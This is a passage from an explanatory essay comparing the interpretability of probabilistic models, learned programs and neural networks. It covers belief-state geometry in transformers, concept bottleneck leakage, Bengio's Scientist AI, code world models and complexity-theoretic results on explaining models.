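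The second distinction is about how engineers build the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. They can divide it into a model, an inference algorithm and a planner, each with its own objective, or train it as one piece. The participant added that if most of the computation goes into inference and planning, the model can be much smaller and use simpler concepts than a neural network that performs equally well. In Go, for example, the rules fit on a page, and with unlimited search they are enough to find the best move in every position. A network that picks moves without searching has to store much of what the search would have found.

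The participant expected both distinctions to let people build more capable systems before running into catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers never intended, with disastrous results. But the distinctions may reduce performance a lot, since end-to-end training is powerful.

Neither distinction depends on whether a system uses probability. A lane detector is usually a neural network, and AlphaGo combined neural networks, which judged positions and suggested moves, with a tree search that engineers wrote. Conversely, engineers can train a Bayes net only for its final decisions. Suppose a phone app uses the garden network to warn of rain whenever the probability of rain exceeds 0.4. If training rewards only correct warnings, a prior probability of 0.3 is as good as the true value of 0.2, because both lead to the same warnings in every situation. The prior in the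 table then no longer has to match how often it rains.

Probability makes it easy to separate a model from its inference algorithm. A joint distribution determines the answer to every question about its variables, so engineers can replace the algorithm without changing the model. But logical rules can also be separated from a theorem prover, and a physics simulator from a planner. People who want computers to learn readable programs hope for something similar.

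Engineers can also divide up systems that contain a large language model. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes a system in which a component outside the language model maintains a probability distribution over a finite list of possible situations, and the language model only chooses the actions. Any language model can be used. An operator can read the whole distribution at every decision, but still can't see how the language model gets from that distribution to an action.

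*Agent-BRACE* (2026) also separates beliefs from actions, but it expresses the beliefs as short sentences, each labeled with how certain the agent is. The researchers chose the topics the beliefs must cover, such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. They train the two parts jointly, which could bring back the problem with the lane detector, because the beliefs that lead to the best actions may not be the most accurate.

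### Turning slow inference into a fast network

Inference and planning can be slow, and a robot may have to act within milliseconds. Engineers can distil them, which means training a fast neural network to imitate their answers. The participant who drew the two distinctions thought this would recover some of the lost speed, though probably only a limited amount, and would bring back some of the alignment problems.

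The garden network shows what gets lost. Suppose engineers train a neural network on its answers, so that it returns 0.49 for rain when the ground is wet and 0.24 when the sprinkler is also known to be on. Then the owner reprograms the sprinkler to run on 60% of days instead of 30%. In the original system, an engineer changes one number in a table, and inference gives the new probability of rain on seeing wet ground:

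0.2 × (0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.9) / 0.5748 = 0.1908 / 0.5748, or about 0.33

When the sprinkler is known to be on, the answer stays at 0.24, as it should. The distilled network may have no weight that represents how often the sprinkler runs, so the engineer has to generate new answers from the corrected model and retrain the network on them.

Mistakes also become harder to trace. When the original system gives a wrong answer, either a table is wrong or the calculation is, and the engineer can check each separately. In the distilled network, the two are mixed together. She can still compare its answers with those of the slow system if she has kept it and it is fast enough to run on a sample of cases. She learns from this how often the network is wrong in such cases, but not what it will do in cases she hasn't tried.

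In *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Yoshua Bengio proposed to "drop the pretense" that a learned inference mechanism approximates the distribution of a model's hidden variables. That distribution may have a huge number of separate peaks, and forcing a network to approximate it in a simple form can hurt performance. He compared the network to someone with a poor command of a foreign language, who can act on an ambiguous sentence without first settling what each word means. Dropping the requirement to approximate the distribution also removes the standard by which an engineer could say that a hidden layer has made a mistake.

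### Networks that learn to do inference

Since 2022, researchers have made discoveries similar to the one in the thought experiment, though mostly in small networks. The researchers use hidden Markov models, which are Bayes nets whose hidden nodes form a chain. At each step, the hidden state changes and produces a visible symbol, or token.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a process that has three hidden states. The first always produces a 0 and leads to the second, which always produces a 1 and leads to the third. The third produces a 0 or a 1 at random and leads back to the first, so the output repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who knows these rules but not the starting state has to infer the current state from the digits, using Bayes' rule. The resulting probabilities for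 the three states are the observer's belief state.

| Digits seen | Probabilities of the three states | Probability that the next digit is 0 | Probability that the digit after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

After a single 0, for example, the process may have been in the first state, which always produces a 0, or in the third, which does so half the time. The first is twice as likely, so the process is now in the second state with probability 2/3. The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit but different ones for the digit after that, so an observer who remembered only the next-digit prediction would lose information needed to predict the following digit.

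Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the next token of a different three-state process from the previous tokens alone. They then used linear regression to test whether the correct belief state could be read from the network's final activations, a list of 64 numbers. The possible belief states of this process form an intricate fractal when plotted, and the regression found a flat slice of the activations that closely reproduced it. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the regression no longer reproduced the fractal.

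They also tried a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction, like the last two rows of the table. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). The network had preserved distinctions that matter only for later tokens, although recovering them by regression required combining the activations of all layers.

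This showed that the beliefs were present, not that the network computed them by anything like Bayes' rule, as Shai and colleagues themselves point out. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for the algorithm. Bayesian updating handles tokens one after another, but a transformer's attention mechanism adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once. They worked out the version of updating that fits this restriction:

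belief = starting belief + sum over tokens of (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

In the three-state example, adding the corrections separately gives the correct probabilities after "0, then 1", which are 0, 0 and 1. After "1, then 0", it gives 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, which can't be probabilities because one is negative. The correct values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The method fails here because it ignores what the tokens imply in combination.

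Piotrowski and colleagues found this kind of constrained updating in transformers trained on the same family of processes as in the first experiment. They predicted the activations after the attention step and how quickly attention should fade with distance. In one network, attention should be multiplied by 0.55 with each further step back, and the measurements agreed closely. The rest of the layer then turned these intermediate activations into ones that matched the true beliefs. This is the closest anyone has come to the discovery imagined in 2022, although the network was tiny and the algorithm was a modified version of the textbook one.

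Training can divide a network's beliefs into parts even when nobody specifies the parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent processes into single tokens, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions. Tracking all combinations together would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The transformer's activations came to occupy about 10 dimensions, with a separate subspace for each process. When the processes weren't quite independent, the networks still tended to represent them separately early in training, even though this made their predictions worse. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two processes that influence each other, with R² of at least 0.992.

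These results weaken the argument for a difference in kind. Engineers who build a Bayes net know its inference algorithm from the start, but researchers can sometimes recover a similar description of a neural network's algorithm.

### Beliefs about states that nobody has named

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden process because they had written it. They gave the regression the correct belief for each sequence and tested whether the network represented it. Someone who has only the network would have to work out what the hidden states are. The data don't fully determine them, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect networks to use the smallest of these models, but its states would still be unlabeled.

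Large language models raise the same difficulty. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V, generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They chose these 40 partly because language models predicted them well, and designed 30 of them for the study, so those 30 were unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Linear probes could read the belief states from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief encoded in the activations with an unrelated one made predictions much worse, whereas suitable replacements left them about as good as before. In Harding's terms, this is evidence of both information and use. But training each probe again required the true hidden Markov model.

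*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language, though the researchers still defined the eight hidden states themselves. They steered one language model through these states while it wrote, then trained a second model on the text. The second model's activations tracked the correct beliefs about the current state, but more noisily than an ideal observer would.

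Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched an ordinary language model, Gemma-2-9B, without knowing in advance which beliefs it might encode. Beliefs about three states form a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner, and beliefs about four states form a tetrahedron. Levinson looked for groups of sparse-autoencoder features whose combined activity had either shape, and found 13 candidates. If a group encodes a belief, the position of its activity within the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five candidates passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

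Levinson also had a language model propose names for the corners. Only one group got names with high confidence, for instructional text, promotional text and metadata, and that group failed both versions of the test for behaving like a belief. The evidence that the model being studied used a group was strongest for one that seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, but a second language model couldn't reliably recognise that group's second-person corner. Levinson calls his findings preliminary, partly because ordinary text has no record of the true hidden states to compare them with.

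The thought experiment already allowed for this, because its "big Bayes net" stays mostly unreadable. A researcher who knows that a network is updating beliefs about three states knows what kind of calculation to expect, and Piotrowski and colleagues used that knowledge to make detailed predictions. But she can't tell from it whether the states represent grammar, the weather or something people have no word for.

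### Neural networks with assigned concepts

One way around this problem is to decide in advance what some of the hidden units should stand for. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network in two parts. The first part predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as "has leaves" or "has a trunk", and the second predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. People have to label the training images for each concept, so each concept unit has a name and a training target.

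*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two parts, ranging roughly from local to end-to-end training. In independent training, the first part learns to predict the concepts, and the second learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the second part learns from the first part's predictions instead. Joint training trains both parts at once and adjusts the first to improve the final answer as well as the concept predictions.

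The concept predictions are usually numbers between 0 and 1, which can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose a model has to tell trees from hedges, its only concept is "has leaves", and everything in the photographs has leaves. The first part might return 0.9 for trees and 0.7 for hedges. Both count as correct with a cut-off of 0.5, but the second part could learn to answer "tree" whenever the number is above 0.8. The true concept carries no information about the answer, while the predicted concept carries 1 bit if half the photographs show trees.

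Researchers call this information leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that people can then no longer read the number as the probability that the concept is present. Leakage also makes manual corrections unreliable. A user who sees that a hedge has leaves might raise 0.7 to 1, and the model would then call the hedge a tree. As *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes, accurate concept predictions therefore don't guarantee that the concepts are an effective bottleneck. Some designs also deliberately let other information about the image bypass the concepts.

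Joint training rewards the first part for creating such differences, because they improve the final answer. Sequential training does not, but the second part can still use differences that happen to exist. In the example, independent training stops the second part from learning to use them, since it is trained only on the true label, which is always 1. Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 is another remedy, although *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* reports that weaker leakage remains.

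Making a model probabilistic doesn't prevent leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs by how much more information about the answer the predicted concepts carried than the true ones. The standard model scored 0.05, one that represents each concept with a longer list of numbers scored 0.10, and a probabilistic version scored highest, at 0.11. The fourth design, ECBM, scored almost 0, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Each model was trained only once, so the difference between 0.10 and 0.11 means little. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that richer representations of concepts tend to leak more.

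Concept bottlenecks still have an advantage over ordinary hidden units. Because a unit labeled "has leaves" has an intended meaning, researchers can measure its error as the departure from that meaning. But people have to choose every concept and label examples of it, so the method covers only concepts they thought of beforehand.

### Scientist AI and variables made of sentences

Bengio has more recently tried to keep meaningful variables without a fixed list of them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to answer questions about the world without having goals of its own. This first version is explicitly divided into a world model, which generates causal theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Because exact inference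 can be intractable, the inference machine is a neural network trained partly on examples that the world model generates. It therefore shares the drawbacks of distilled inference, although its designers expect more computation to bring it reliably closer to the right probabilities.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal version. Each variable is a sentence that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A neural network called the Predictor takes some sentences as context and another as the question, and returns a probability. Training should bring this probability close to the posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule would give given all the data. A second network, the Explainer, generates further sentences that could help explain the answer. Anything resembling planning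 belongs in separate, auditable code.

The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average over the Explainer's suggestions. Asked how probable wet ground is in the garden, it might simply return a number. Or the Explainer might suggest the sentence "It rained", and the Predictor would then supply three probabilities: 0.2 for rain, 0.927 for wet ground if it rained and 0.24 if it didn't. Together they give

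0.2 × 0.927 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.3774

If the direct answer is 0.5, the two routes disagree, and training penalises such disagreements. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that without agreement, a system's answer depends on how someone breaks up the question. It also cites earlier evidence that language models violate even simpler rules of probability.

Scientist AI uses labels in its calculations. The Predictor takes the words as input, and different words normally lead to a different answer. So Wentworth's premise that a model's calculations don't use its labels is false for this system. But his conclusion depends on how hard it is to check whether a label is true, and a system can use a label incorrectly.

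For example, the Predictor might treat "the bridge is safe" as if it meant "engineers would call the bridge safe". The two readings give the same answer unless the engineers are wrong, which is when the difference matters most. Bengio and colleagues designed the training data to guard against this. Most text enters as a record that somebody made a claim, and the system reserves plain factual sentences for things like direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses. For each recorded claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations.

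Even so, Bengio and colleagues say that wording alone doesn't fix what a sentence means to the Predictor. They argue that the Predictor will learn the intended meaning because a single fact can explain many observations, including measurements, paraphrases, translations and claims by unrelated people. A hidden variable with a different meaning would give a more complicated explanation of the same evidence. This argument resembles the use of sparsity to choose between verbal skill and general ability, and it has the same weakness, since the simplest explanation may not be the intended one. If most of the evidence consists of claims by people who share a mistake, "people would say so" might fit nearly as well as "it is so". The garden network's numbers stayed consistent when its variables became sleep and exercise, so checking that the probabilities are consistent wouldn't reveal the problem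 either. Bengio and colleagues state as an assumption that the Predictor understands language adequately, and suggest testing this with paraphrases, contradictions and pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they state a fact or report a claim.

Those tests are easier than finding out what an unknown neuron tracks, because the researcher starts with a sentence that says what the variable should mean. This is true even of hidden variables that no person chose, since the Explainer proposes them as sentences. The hidden variables in a topic model or a learned Bayes net don't come with such sentences. This answers part of the label argument, but the answer comes from using language. The probabilities make the sentences' truth values consistent with each other but don't connect them to the world.

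The Predictor's hidden units have no sentences attached. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could hold non-verbal beliefs that the Explainer never expresses, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of getting a model to reveal everything it knows. They argue that such beliefs could do serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, which they think training is unlikely to produce. The design is also unfinished, because the paper lists requirements for turning ordinary text into suitable records but gives no complete method for doing it.

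## Size, and whether readable structure survives it

Scientist AI's variables are readable sentences, but a system that models the whole world might need more of them than anyone could read in a lifetime. A similar worry applies to concept bottlenecks and systems with assigned parts, since most of the examples that make them look readable are small.

A later review of *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* illustrates this worry with numbers. Suppose deep learning needs N unlabeled parameters to solve a problem and a probabilistic program needs M. The reviewer finds it plausible that M is much smaller than N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, deep learning is obviously less interpretable, and Wentworth's title is wrong. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, basically nobody can interpret either model. Calling deep learning less interpretable may still be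 literally true in that case, but it is misleading, and the title fits better.

In both pairs, the network has 1,000 times as many parameters as the probabilistic program. Someone who studied one parameter per second would need 5 seconds for the small program and 83 minutes for the matching network. For the large pair, she would need about 32,000 years and 32 million years. So a large difference in size helps a reader only if it makes one of the models small enough to study. Any difference in kind that results is superficial in Adler's sense, because it depends on a difference in degree.

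Someone replied to the reviewer that M usually isn't much smaller. Nonparametric probabilistic models, which can grow more complex as they get more data, would generally need about as many parameters as deep learning models. A probabilistic model can be far smaller if people understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in some physics experiments, or if the data are too noisy to support anything more complicated. Neither condition seems to hold for a model of all human text. Neither the reviewer nor the person who replied gave measurements, so the values of M and N for realistic tasks are guesses.

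Programmers rarely read a program from end to end, but judging interpretability by parameter count also assumes that people have to read a model that way. To find out why a web browser's back button fails, an engineer reads the code that handles page history and ignores most of the rest. If a large model is similarly divided into parts that can be read separately, a person may be able to answer many questions about it without understanding all of it.

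### Learned programs that people can read

Tan Zhi Xuan was the participant who distinguished structural from naming interpretability in 2022. In *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, Xuan describes the argument as coming from someone who works on probabilistic programming. Xuan did a PhD at MIT under Vikash Mansinghka and Josh Tenenbaum, and is now an assistant professor at the National University of Singapore. Xuan argued that methods for learning programs usually produce readable structure because people design the set of possible programs the algorithm searches. Xuan's two examples came from the supervisors' research groups.

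In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published a model that learns handwritten characters as small drawing programs. Each program specifies the number of strokes, the short pen movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones, such as at the end of the previous stroke or partway along it. The model also describes how drawings of the same character vary from person to person. Given a single image of a new character, it searches for programs likely to have produced it.

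Lake and colleagues showed people and models a new drawing and asked which of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet it matched, given one example of each. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, the model that represents characters as drawing programs 3.3%, and the best neural network in the comparison 8%. A reader can look at a learned program and see, for example, that it draws a vertical stroke and then a curve from its midpoint. The algorithm learned typical pen movements from other alphabets, but the researchers had decided that characters consist of strokes, movements and relations.

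Feras Saad, Mansinghka and colleagues did something similar for time series in 2019. Their programs describe a series by combining simple components, such as a linear trend, a repeating pattern or noise. Adding a trend to a repeating pattern gives seasonal ups and downs around a rising line, while multiplying them can give seasonal swings that grow over time. Another operation switches between two descriptions at a particular date. The algorithm samples many programs that fit the data. If 92 out of 100 contain a repeating component, it estimates a probability of 0.92 that the series is periodic. A computer can check which components the programs contain, so nobody has to interpret a hidden variable.

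In *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages*, Baudart, Hirzel and Mandel (2018) write that a probabilistic model's predictions can come with an explanation in the concepts of the field it describes if its components correspond directly to those concepts. The examples above meet this condition. Writing a model as a program doesn't guarantee that correspondence, since a neural network is also a program. Xuan made the same point and added that neural networks use a more restricted set of operations.

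Steven Byrnes was willing to believe that Lake's model has readable structure, but he doubted that the structure would survive in a model of everything. Such a model would have to include the usual colour of tires, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day, and when to try a particular inequality in a maths problem. It might be a billion times more complicated than a model of handwritten characters. He also doubted that anyone could automatically label in English the intuitions that the physicist Ed Witten uses to think about mathematics, or that Martin Luther King used to write speeches.

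Xuan replied that large, readable models already exist, even if no single person understands all of one. Xuan cited the Unity game engine, which simulates a configurable physical world; RenderMan, Pixar's software for computing how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread around the world. Someone can look up how GLEAMviz handles recovery from an infection without studying its travel data.

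These programs are good evidence that size alone doesn't destroy readable structure. But people wrote them, and each covers a field that science had already divided into parts. RenderMan needs the laws of optics, but a user supplies the scene, so it can render a wedding without representing what a wedding is. Xuan acknowledged that the difficult step is getting an algorithm to write such models, and that program synthesis was still in its infancy. Readable programs might also perform worse in some areas, such as low-level vision, though perhaps not in others, such as how furniture parts fit together.

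Byrnes and Xuan agreed on more than their exchange suggests, because Xuan was comparing the interpretability of learned programs and deep networks, while Byrnes was asking whether either would be readable enough. Byrnes accepted that learned programs would probably be more interpretable, but thought both would be very hard to interpret by the time they reached general intelligence. When another participant, gwern, suggested that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful, Byrnes called this an exaggeration, because even the character recogniser is useful. He would have said instead that such a model is too simple for artificial general intelligence.

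### World models that language models write

Since that exchange, language models have become much better at writing code, and researchers use them to write world models, which are programs that predict how an environment will change. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes how a language model writes the world model and a computer then runs it as ordinary code that people can inspect and test. This also eases the problem of names, because language models normally give variables descriptive names.

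Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used this method to model two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Instead of writing one large program, a language model writes hundreds of small ones. One might state that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that the player moves left at a speed of 2 when the action is LEFT and the player is on a platform. The system turns each program into a probability distribution over what happens next and combines them:

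P(next observation | history) ∝ product over programs of (program's probability)^weight

Suppose one program gives a probability of 0.9 to the player moving left and 0.1 to stopping, while another, about walls, gives the opposite. If their weights, which act as exponents, are 1 and 2, moving left gets 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 and stopping gets 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. After normalization, the combined model gives stopping a probability of 0.9. Programs that make no prediction about the player's speed give every value the same probability and cancel out, so a reader can ignore them. But she needs every program that does make one, along with its weight, and the weights come from the same sort of gradient-based fitting used for neural networks.

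Piriyakulkij and colleagues keep the programs separate partly by avoiding shared hidden variables, which are the hardest type of variable to name. A hidden variable for how long the player had been falling, for example, would become an input to every program, and all of the programs might need updating. Each program works from the recorded history instead.

The agent received a demonstration lasting less than a minute and then took at most 3,000 steps in the game. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 100 points, while a standard learning method without a world model still had none after 20 million steps. It also scored 100 in a rearranged version with more enemies and ladders. In Pong it lost by about 12 points on average, which was better than the other methods did with little data. The standard method won by 17 after 20 million steps.

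The learned models run to more than 4,000 lines, but the readable code covers only part of the task. It doesn't model what anything looks like, and it takes its objects from a separate detector that the researchers had to adapt by hand for each game. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also write that Atari and the real world are too complex to be simulated perfectly by any program that a system could effectively learn. *One Life to Learn* (2025) attempts a related task with even less data, inferring the laws of a partly random environment from one episode of exploration.

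Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested a coding agent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of human-solvable games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The agent wrote a Python model of each game, checked that it reproduced every earlier observation, and used it to plan. As the agent played, a program compared each predicted screen with the real one and stopped at the first mismatch. The agent was also repeatedly told to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules. With GPT-5.5 it completed 15 of the 25 public games, and its average efficiency score relative to humans was 58%. With GPT-5.4 it completed 8 and scored 41%. These results show that agents can write working models of unfamiliar games, but don't show that they need such models to play them. Rodionov hadn't been able to test the private games.

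Readable rules can also make long predictions more reliable. If a system predicts each step separately and is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that it gets 20 steps in a row right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A program with the right rules makes no such errors. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a preprint led by a company, tested this on three small simulated worlds, including a hospital queue. Programs written by a language model predicted every step correctly in all 24 test runs of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted one step at a time got none of the runs entirely right.

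However, passing the automatic checks didn't guarantee correct rules. Every program from a weaker language model passed, but none got all the rules right. Schwoebel and colleagues limit their claims to worlds whose state people can write down as named variables.

*Code World Model* (2026) uses code written by an agent to determine what happens in a simulated world, and a neural network to turn this into realistic video. A reader can learn from the code why a door opened, but not why the network drew the door's shadow as it did.

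This work supports Xuan's claim that algorithms can produce programs with readable structure, and it does so in settings more complicated than handwritten characters. It does less to answer Byrnes, because a game has far fewer rules than the world, and the researchers mostly leave perception to other systems. They also measured scores and accuracy, which don't show how well a person can understand 4,000 lines of weighted programs.

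### What readable parts imply together

Small, readable parts can also be hard to reason about together, because exact inference in Bayes nets is NP-hard. Gregory Cooper proved this in 1990 by showing that a fast inference method could also be used to quickly determine whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables meets a list of conditions.

To turn such a puzzle into a Bayes net, we make each variable a fair coin toss and give each condition a node that is on if the condition holds. A chain of further nodes checks whether all the conditions hold. Suppose the conditions are "A or B" and "not both A and B". Two of the four equally likely combinations of A and B meet both conditions, so the last node is on with probability 0.5. In general, that probability is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Every table in the net is small enough to read at a glance,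 but with hundreds of variables we may be unable to work out that probability.

Dan Roth showed in 1996 that exact inference is as hard as counting all the solutions of such a puzzle, and that approximation doesn't generally avoid the problem. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two, for example, has to be zero when, and only when, the true probability is zero, so it would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

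How hard inference is depends on the graph. In a chain of 100 yes-or-no nodes, it takes a few hundred simple calculations. In a square grid of 900 such nodes, the standard exact methods may need tables with about 2³⁰ (a billion) entries. The difference comes mostly from how the nodes are connected, since inference would still be easy in nine separate chains of 100 nodes, which have as many nodes as the grid.

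### Ranking models by the cost of explaining them

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of hardness to define interpretability. For a given question, one class of models is more interpretable than another if answering the question about its models takes fundamentally less computation. The paper considers models whose inputs and output are all yes-or-no, and questions about a single decision.

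Suppose a journal's program rejects a paper. The author might ask for the smallest change that would have got it accepted, or for the smallest set of facts that guaranteed the rejection whatever else was true, such as having more than 10 pages and a small font. If the editor proposes a set of facts, the author can ask whether it is sufficient for rejection. She might also ask how many of the possible papers with certain facts the program would accept.

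Barceló and colleagues compare three classes of models. Free binary decision diagrams are like decision trees, but their branches can merge, and no path tests the same input twice. Perceptrons compare one weighted sum with a threshold. Multilayer networks have hidden units as well.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the decision | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
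| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given reason sufficient? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Number of accepted cases | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are even harder than those.

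The first three questions are easy to answer about a perceptron because its inputs contribute separately to the total. Suppose a perceptron accepts a paper if 3a + 2b + c is at least 4. When a, b and c are all 1, the total is 6 and the paper is accepted. Changing only a to 0 lowers the total to 3, so the paper is rejected. If a and b are 1, the paper is accepted whatever the value of c, because the total is at least 5. For a larger perceptron, a computer can rank the inputs by how much they contribute and work down the list.

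Hidden units remove this shortcut because they can act as logic gates. The unit g(rain + sprinkler − 1) from the wet-ground network is on exactly when both inputs are, and g(1 − rain) is on exactly when it doesn't rain. An engineer can combine such units to build any logical formula into a network, so questions about networks can be as hard as questions about formulas. More layers can make these questions harder. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change is fundamentally harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under a technical assumption about complexity classes and a limit on the precision of the weights.

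This ranking agrees with the common view that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than deep networks, but it doesn't directly test Bayes nets. It indirectly covers one simple kind, the naive Bayes classifier with yes-or-no inputs, which adds up the evidence from each input and compares the total with a threshold, so apart from rounding it makes its decisions like a perceptron. A general Bayes net would probably do badly, because if it has unobserved nodes, even computing its decision for one case can be intractable, whereas a multilayer network computes its output in a single quick pass.

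### Whether a complexity class marks a kind

A problem is either solvable in polynomial time or not, so complexity classes look like the kind of formal property that Economos thought least likely to come in degrees. They also describe more than size, because questions about perceptrons and multilayer networks get harder at fundamentally different rates as the models grow. If a complexity boundary separated all Bayes nets from all neural networks, that would be a strong argument for a difference in kind.

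But both families contain easy and hard cases. Inference is easy in tree-shaped Bayes nets and intractable in Bayes nets generally. Several questions are easy to answer for a neural network with one layer and hard for networks with more. Which model is easier also depends on the question. Perceptrons are easier than decision diagrams when the author wants the smallest sufficient reason, but harder when she wants to count accepted papers.

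A complexity class also describes the hardest cases in a collection of models as their size grows without limit, so a particular network in the class may still be easy to explain. The wet-ground network belongs to a class for which some questions are intractable, but anyone can check its four input combinations by hand. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on worst cases, and they don't claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability. Most definitions of interpretability refer to human understanding, and a calculation that takes a computer a second may still be far too long for a person to follow.

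### Complex worlds need complex predictors

Byrnes is pessimistic partly because the world is so complicated. Legg (2006) seems to formalize this intuition in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He measures the complexity of an endless sequence of zeros and ones by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit, and it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to complexity n must have a complexity of at least about n.

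Given any predictor, we can write a program that repeatedly runs it and outputs the opposite of the digit it predicts. The predictor is wrong about every digit of the resulting sequence. But the program is just the predictor plus a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A simple predictor therefore always fails on some simple sequence, and one that can learn all sequences up to a high complexity can't be simple.

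The theorem holds for any predictor that a computer can run, so it applies to both probabilistic models and neural networks. Legg also proved that, in any fixed system of mathematical axioms, no proof can establish that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given level of complexity once that level passes some threshold. He estimates the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices.

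It is less clear how far this result applies to predicting the actual world. A simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences, such as a million random digits followed by zeros forever, because it only has to be right eventually. Legg describes a short predictor that runs all programs up to a growing length and predicts using one that matches the data so far. Given unlimited computing power, it learns every sequence whose digits don't take an astronomical time to compute. The sequences that force a predictor to be complex are therefore ones that nobody could generate in practice. Legg notes that a version of the theorem holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time, so something like it may well apply to real systems. But it doesn't establish how complex a model of ordinary text has to be.

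A complex model also isn't necessarily hard to read. A telephone directory can't be compressed much, because names and numbers follow few rules, but anyone can use it. Legg's theorem is about the length of the shortest description, and a long description may consist of many simple entries.

### Whether opacity was inevitable

The pseudonymous essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) also argues mainly from the complexity of the world. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, who blame deep learning's opacity on its huge grids of trained numbers and want a more readable alternative. 1a3orn argues that evolution and decades of research have produced general intelligence, or anything close to it, only from large numbers of simple connected units. Among such systems, grids of numbers are relatively easy to study because, unlike brains, they are digital and work in synchronised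 steps. 1a3orn adds that any model that predicted all human text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to interpret at first, because its representations would have to cover everything people write about.

This plausibly explains why such models are large, but 1a3orn also claims that their opacity has little or nothing to do with deep learning. OpenAI's experiment with sparse networks counts against that claim, because changing how the networks were connected made their calculations easier to trace, although the subject matter was the same. Superposition also counts against it, because researchers need a sparse autoencoder to separate features that share units, and a model with one variable per concept wouldn't require that step. A later reviewer of the essay was more hopeful about such methods, writing that Anthropic's 2024 work on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet supported the idea that people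 can make sense of these grids if their contents are organised and regular.

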